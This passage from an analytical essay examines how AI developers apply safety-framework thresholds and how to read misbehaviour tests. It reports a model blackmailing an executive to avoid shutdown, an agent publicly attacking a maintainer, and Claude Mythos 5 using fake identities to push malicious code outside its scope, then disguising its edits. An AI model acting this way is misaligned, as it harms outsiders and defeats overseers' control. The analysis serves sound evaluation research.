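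OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It is working on a framework for the practice.

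Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier policies listed the controls that future models would need, but the company came to find such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Developers can then account for dangers that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong. It is easier to check whether a company has installed a particular control.

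### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The most detailed ratings come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they provided quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

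The companies justified their thresholds poorly. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The researchers argue that without a stated tolerance, companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are at the right level. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking.

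Independent checks were also rare. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it.

The companies could fix some of these problems by copying each other. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance and turning it into thresholds, would bring a score of only 39%. Companies could therefore improve governance mostly by choosing to adopt existing practices, but better thresholds probably also require research that nobody has finished.

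The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a thorough document would outscore a careful one with a brief document. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned its 34%. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, and they recommend change logs so that outsiders can tell a retreat from a sensible correction. Anthropic's current policy has one, with short explanations for most of its revisions.

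The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Many of its 33 indicators, which span six domains, concern practices outside the frameworks, so a company could improve its grade without making its thresholds any clearer.

New laws may discourage companies from publishing exact pass marks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Regulators can more easily prove a violation if a company has committed to an exact pass mark than if it has only promised to act "as appropriate".

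## What happened when capability results came near a company's threshold?

Before California's law took effect, Anthropic published exact limits for several of its tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The model stayed under the limit in the most important test, but Anthropic applied stronger safeguards anyway. Other developers have since had results near a threshold, and they also relied on judgement to decide what to do, whether or not they had set a numerical limit.

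### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with the tools available in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, a model also needed that protection if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below this threshold. Anthropic could therefore apply ASL-3 protection to Opus 4 without showing that the model had reached the threshold.

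The test closest to the wording of the threshold was an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans on how well they handled the key steps. The control group averaged 25%, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

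Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 capability.

That caution was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's average. If the controls had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of nearly 2.9 times, which is over the limit. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either side of that average, so a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

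The upper limit of fivefold uplift was impossible to reach, because the controls scored 25% and five times that is 125%. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, but the model could have reached that only if it meant a score of 80% rather than a gain of 80 points over the controls. The trial was much better suited to reassuring Anthropic than to showing that the model was dangerous.

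The other biological tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% counts as evidence for it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on more than 80% | Better on 17 of 33 |
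| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four |

Some of these results were less informative than they look. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic considered that test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between models. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons knowledge questions, but Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. On the first long virology task, the finished models outscored the versions without safeguards, even though testers use those versions because they expect them to reveal more ability.

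Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Everyone in the planning trial made critical errors too. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and concluded that the model was still far below the next threshold, ASL-4.

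A false alarm would also have caused little disruption, so weak evidence was enough for Anthropic to act. The company had started work on the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, and the restrictions on what users could ask were narrow.

Sonnet 4 attracted less attention, but the decision not to apply ASL-3 to it also took judgement. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. The planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion.

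Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release the first real test of the policy Anthropic had adopted in 2023. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the company's evaluations supported its decision to apply stricter safeguards. One reason for doubt was Epoch AI's finding that AI systems had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it on most public multiple-choice biology benchmarks. A high score therefore reveals little about whether a novice could build anything. Anthropic conceded part of this in its system card, saying it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

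### ChatGPT agent's precautionary rating

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision without a numerical limit. ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did this without "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help.

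OpenAI reasoned that several improvements could together move a model across the High threshold, even if each might look minor on its own. Earlier models had already been very close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better.

The test scores could have supported either decision, depending on which experts the agent was compared with. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier OpenAI models, but all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than any earlier model but lower than the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%). On questions about practical knowledge that people usually learn only by doing, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

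Small changes in method also moved scores across these lines. In an earlier system card, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 43% on the protocol questions with web access, one point above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to stop models from looking up the answers, and o3's score fell below the median.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, found a clearer improvement on tasks that required searching the literature. The agent answered four of ten very hard questions of this type, while o3 averaged 1.5. It could not answer the 15 hardest virology questions that SecureBio chose. During two other tests, the product seemed to change. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running a long series of searches, and its scores dropped below o3's. The scores on those two tests probably understate what the agent could do when it searched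 at length.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that rarely refused. They thought it could help people significantly, particularly graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. The threshold concerns novices, who the experts thought would still need practical skills and judgement. The agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. This was evidence of a real danger, though not quite the one the threshold describes. OpenAI also added protections against misuse by people with expertise.

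Because of the rating, OpenAI's case for releasing the agent depended on its safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added an automated monitor, which caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test. Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions trying to get past the safeguards, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In those cases, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was allowed. The Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient on the basis of an internal report, and the public received a summary that left out details that could help attackers.

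Reactions to the system card depended on what people wanted from it. NTI's *Risky Business*, from an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for the detail it published. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, agreed that the agent might well be dangerous but called it "very unclear" how OpenAI translates scores into risk, or which results would concern the company. The post's best example was o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without a High rating, although it outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift.

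If the agent was only slightly better than o3, and OpenAI could not rule out danger from the agent, it is hard to see how the company had ruled it out for o3. OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently, such as the agent's ability to combine many sources, but nobody could work out that reason from the scores alone.

### Gemini and the alert threshold

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with extra safeguards in the meantime. Google withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

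The alert was over by November. Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on a set of laboratory benchmarks, with a notable gain over Deep Think on one of them, and showed no significant change on a virology test, so it was not obviously weaker at biology. But the threshold had changed. In August, the critical level described a model that could significantly assist someone with few resources, giving them a substantially greater ability to cause a mass-casualty event. After a September revision, it described uplift that would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google called the new version better calibrated to real-world harm.

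The change is defensible, and close to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to derive capability thresholds from risk. But Google acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain, and the conclusion now depends more on those estimates and less on what the model can do. Google didn't publish a verdict on Gemini 3 Pro under the old definition, which would have shown how much of the change in the result came from the model and how much from the new definition.

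Google tested its models on 12 hard hacking challenges, each covering one skill, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. Gemini 2.5 models solved six and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly, so they counted them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the alert for hacking, and Gemini 3 Pro's score was also above the alert threshold.

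Google had expected the older challenges to become too easy and had built 13 harder ones, which simulate complete attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

Caution is still warranted because the results from the harder challenges were preliminary and Google published few details about them. The count of complete attacks may also miss some of what matters, because a model that fails every complete attack may still save a skilled attacker a great deal of work, and Google's own threat model is about reducing the cost of an attack. Google's cybersecurity experts made the final decision after reviewing the results, and the company kept its extra safeguards in place.

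Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at hacking and again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the model card reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An alert that continues through several releases may become routine and no longer signal that something has changed. In July 2026, Google DeepMind vice president Helen King said that Google's models had not yet reached a critical level in biology, and that the company would not launch a model that had reached one without appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

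### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nobody disputed that the model had crossed this threshold, but there was an argument about what the threshold required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

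OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model.

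The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A company that explains an ambiguous rule in the same document where it applies the rule has an obvious interest in the reading that lets it proceed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original text did not look ambiguous at all. The Midas Project argued that even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

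OpenAI's reading also made the decision depend on long-range autonomy, which it acknowledged it has no definitive way to assess. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy the framework means, but it makes the proxy tests harder to accept without seeing more of them.

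OpenAI had been more cautious about uncertainty seven months earlier, when it applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent because it could not be sure that the model was below the biological threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it decided that certain safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated autonomy in proxy tests. There may be good reasons for the difference, since a pandemic could be far worse than a misbehaving coding tool.

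The dispute had legal consequences because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own rules and change them.

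High ratings soon became common. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it treated both new GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. The company was offering these models to the general public. A year earlier, it had applied the High level to one product as a precaution.

### The unpublished loss-of-control assessments

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September 2026, was about results that nobody outside OpenAI had seen. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would assess each new model for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier in each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*,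 found no risk tiers in the system cards for any of them.

For hacking and weapons, the gap was partly a matter of labelling, because OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level, so readers could learn that OpenAI thought Astra could carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so readers had no tier or dedicated assessment to use as a direct substitute.

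OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project considers the Frontier Governance Framework a set of promises that OpenAI is legally required to keep. If the Midas Project is right, three releases should have included a separate verdict in each category but did not, whereas on OpenAI's account readers should not expect one.

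The absence of a published tier isn't evidence that any of the models was dangerous. OpenAI may have assessed loss of control privately and found nothing worrying, or it may not have assessed it at all. Outsiders had particular reason to want to know which, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July. Critics could dispute OpenAI's stated conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, but OpenAI stated no conclusion about loss of control for these models.

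### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic raised the alarm over hacking in April 2026, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. Citing a leap in the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. This response was more restrictive than the ones described above, since the companies had released all of those models to ordinary customers.

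Some people suspected that the danger was exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

An attacker has to exploit a flaw to do damage, whereas a defender mostly has to find it and fix it. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's reason for withholding the model from the public better than it supports the hope that early access would give defenders a large advantage. If other developers keep to the earlier trend, they would catch up in about seven months, so the restriction could help for only a limited time.

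On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. As with Opus 4, Anthropic considered the model dangerous without safeguards but released it because it was satisfied with them. A threshold had required the safeguards for Opus 4, but for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had not committed in advance to any level of hacking ability at which it would restrict a model, or to any condition for lifting the restriction.

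### What an outsider could check

| Case | Number or judgement? | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A numerical limit, then a judgement that the score was too close to it | The uplift calculation and several other limits, but not the full rubric |
| ChatGPT agent | Judgement about accumulated progress | Scores against expert baselines, but not what score counts as High |
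| Gemini 3 Pro, hacking | A test score for the alert, then expert judgement | The number of challenges solved, but little about the harder ones |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Judgement about autonomy and the meaning of a rule | The wording of the rule, but not a definitive measure of autonomy |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Judgement, with no threshold for hacking | Progress against the earlier trend |

Opus 4 is the easiest case to check. Readers who trust Anthropic's data can recalculate the uplift, see how close it was to 2.8, notice that the upper limit could not be reached, and come to a different conclusion from the company's. But they can't reconstruct the threat analysis that produced the limit. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results because they were sensitive, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers.

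This level of detail was unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated biology and chemistry reporting as highly detailed for Opus 4 and moderately detailed for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found none for DeepSeek's R1. The developers with the most visible alarms may therefore be those that test and publish the most, and their models are not necessarily more dangerous than those of companies that report nothing.

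STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make such reports easier to judge. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies while developing it, and wrote the first version for chemical and biological benchmarks. A developer following the standard should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the model and any human comparison group scored, and how it interpreted the results.

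By these criteria, OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent was strong on human comparisons. For the protocol questions, it gave the number of scientists who took the test, their qualifications and their scores. It was weaker on interpretation because it didn't explain how much each result contributed to the rating. Anthropic's table of limits and scores was better on this point. Readers also need some assurance that a low score reflects the model's full ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether that model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed.

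STREAM, a reporting template for biology benchmarks, would have helped less with the other disputes. It can't settle whether "High" hacking ability triggers safeguards on its own or only together with autonomy, or show that a test resembles a real attack, however fully the developer describes the test. Publishing everything would also sometimes be dangerous, as when a rubric lists the steps for making a weapon. In those cases, a reviewer with confidential access could check the reasoning and publish a conclusion, as long as the company could not suppress it.

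Checks of this kind matter most when a company decides not to raise the alarm. With Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the companies explained at length why they were being cautious, and if they were wrong, the main result was some unnecessary safeguards. A mistaken decision about Sonnet 4 or o3 would have left a dangerous model without needed safeguards. Anthropic published Sonnet 4's scores beside those of Opus 4, so readers could at least compare the two. Readers could see that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists, but they had no explanation of why that was acceptable.

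## When is a model's misbehaviour in a test a cause for alarm?

People who disagreed about o3 agreed that its score meant the model knew a lot of virology. A high rate of blackmail or sabotage is harder to interpret because the testers chose the situation that produced it. In another situation, the same model might never misbehave, or might do so every time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this kind of testing "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capability.

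### Why the rates are hard to interpret

Testers usually learn more about a model's capabilities when they try harder to elicit them, because a model that completes a task can clearly do it. Trying harder to elicit misbehaviour can make the result less informative. If testers remove every acceptable option and tell the model to succeed no matter what, any misbehaviour may tell them more about the scenario than about how the model would behave in real use.

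The rate of misbehaviour also depends on which runs are counted. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. By July it had found three in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests where the model might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which found four cases, or one in 120 million. The rate fell even though Claude's behaviour had not improved. Only about 9 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so most of the others probably gave the model little chance to break into anything.

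Behaviour too rare to show up in a test can still matter. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 runs, it will do so about 100 times in 10 million runs by customers.

Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the other results for the effect.

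### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a goal and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

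In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. This counts against the view that the model was only playing along with an obvious story. But the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, so something else in its reasoning could have influenced both that conclusion and its behaviour.

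Anthropic's researchers reported that they had not seen such behaviour in real use and that they had deliberately limited the models' options. They still advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human supervision. These conditions were easily left out when others reported the result. A TechCrunch headline, for example, reported Anthropic as saying that most AI models "will resort to blackmail", which presents a result from one scenario as a forecast.

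### "Lessons from a Chimp"

A month later, researchers at AISI argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) that this whole line of research was repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes human language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took such moments as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimp, Nim. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

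Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. People often retell the story of GPT-4 deceiving a gig worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested using the gig-work site and did the browsing for the model.

Many of the studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two instructions, and researchers can report this as resistance to shutdown. The same wavering would not cause alarm if the instructions conflicted over something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

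Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, not only examples of it, compare it with a proper control, and define what would count as scheming. They also want researchers to be more careful with words that imply a mind. Deception, for instance, requires an agent to mislead someone while privately holding an accurate view of the facts, and experimenters should show both before using the word.

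The blackmail study did publish its rates, so the complaint about anecdotes hardly applies to it. A stronger criticism is that its scenario was unrealistic. Summerfield and colleagues note that, by the study authors' own account, the scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study showed that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. The critics compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage doesn't predict how they will behave at home.

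One reply they anticipate is that a single bad transcript is enough to justify alarm if the worst case is catastrophic. They answer that it is like a tennis player wrongly calling one ball out: the player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repetition can show which.

Another reply is that people should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. Summerfield and colleagues object that this invites groupthink. The alarm rule can satisfy both sides, because the stakes affect the threshold for acting, not the probability that the model is scheming. Someone who thinks a missed schemer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm can act at a probability of 1% without overstating the evidence.

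A third reply is that a model's inclination to scheme hardly matters if it is capable of scheming. Those who disagree accept that capability creates a risk, but consider it a different order of risk, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do".

Some evidence has since come from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's follow-up study from summer 2026 cites a case involving an autonomous agent. After a volunteer rejected the agent's contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case can't establish how often this happens, but this one did not come from a test scenario built around a fictional company.

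### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

The next case came from AISI itself in July 2026, a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release. The institute was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access available and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

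In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. The mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

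AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and said this alone warranted attention. It did not know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or how far the model had taken the situation to be real.

Others read the same facts differently. Stokel-Walker's *Scientific American* article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, appeared under a headline about agents going "rogue". The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and missing filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which was about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely.

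Willison explains well how the incident happened, but a result can be unsurprising and still alarming. Someone who already expected models to attack strangers when nothing stopped them has learned little from the test, and may have been alarmed before it.

### What AISI found on replay

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its work so far, along with as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. They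 also separately asked the model about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Only an explicit instruction not to attack made a large difference, and even then the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

| Test of Mythos 5 | What counted | Result |
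|---|---|---|
| Original exercise | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
| Replay with 16 additions | Continuing the attack, or preparing to | 25 of 25 |
| Replay with an instruction not to attack as well | Continuing the attack, or preparing to | 3 of 25 |
| 100 new simulated scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |

People could quote the 100% to cause alarm or the 12% to reassure. The replay began after the model had settled on its plan, so the 100% measures how often it continued, not how often it would start. AISI makes a similar distinction in its tests for sabotage of safety research, some of which start fresh while others start partway through an attempt.

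Anyone running such tests can learn from the drop to 3 in 25 that an explicit prohibition was far more effective than information about who would be harmed. AISI had not included a prohibition in July because it thought one might be unnecessary for models trained to behave well. But Summerfield and colleagues' argument that a compliant model is a lesser risk does not cover this model, because it still disobeyed the prohibition three times.

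Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, and identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, the model inferred from a file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. In another, it reasoned that no legitimate exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. Every invalid argument favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 made more of them than any other model compared.

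They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is indirect. The phrase is the kind of language about mental states that their colleagues at AISI had warned about a year earlier. In other respects, the replay comes much closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, because it varied one thing at a time, compared several models and counted the results. The finding that the errors all pointed the same way does not depend on what the pattern is called.

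Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

In the 100 new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 never tried, but its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm. A low rate can therefore mean a model lacks the skill to misbehave, in which case a more capable successor could be worse. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason, because in 89% of its runs the model concluded that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

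### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day AISI published its findings. The company had previously discussed the incident mainly as a problem of test design, but it now called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested.

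XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement over why newer Claude models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to credit the improvement to training.

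This disagreement matters a great deal because customers use the newer models. If Anthropic fixed the fault in training, the alarm is about a model that it has already improved on. If the newer models have only become better at spotting tests, their low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere. More runs of the same scenarios would not settle the matter. It would be better to use scenarios that the models can't recognise as tests, which is at least sometimes possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier AISI tests that models could not reliably tell from real use.

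### Which criterion decides the verdict?

People judging these cases rely on five criteria, usually without saying how much weight they give to each.

| Criterion | Blackmail study | Mythos 5 test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Up to 96% in one scenario | 9 of 43 runs, not independent |
| Realism | Fictional company, few other options | Real people, but filters off |
| Severity if real | Coercion of one person | Harm to a project's users |
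| Evidence of intent | Written plans, under heavy pressure | Concealment, but also claims that the target was simulated |
| Persistence after correction | Instructions reduced blackmail but did not end it | Continued despite new information, mostly stopped when told to |

Press coverage of the blackmail study focused on how often the blackmail occurred, since 96% is a memorable number. Summerfield and colleagues were less alarmed because they gave more weight to realism and intent, though neither side had to dispute the other's facts.

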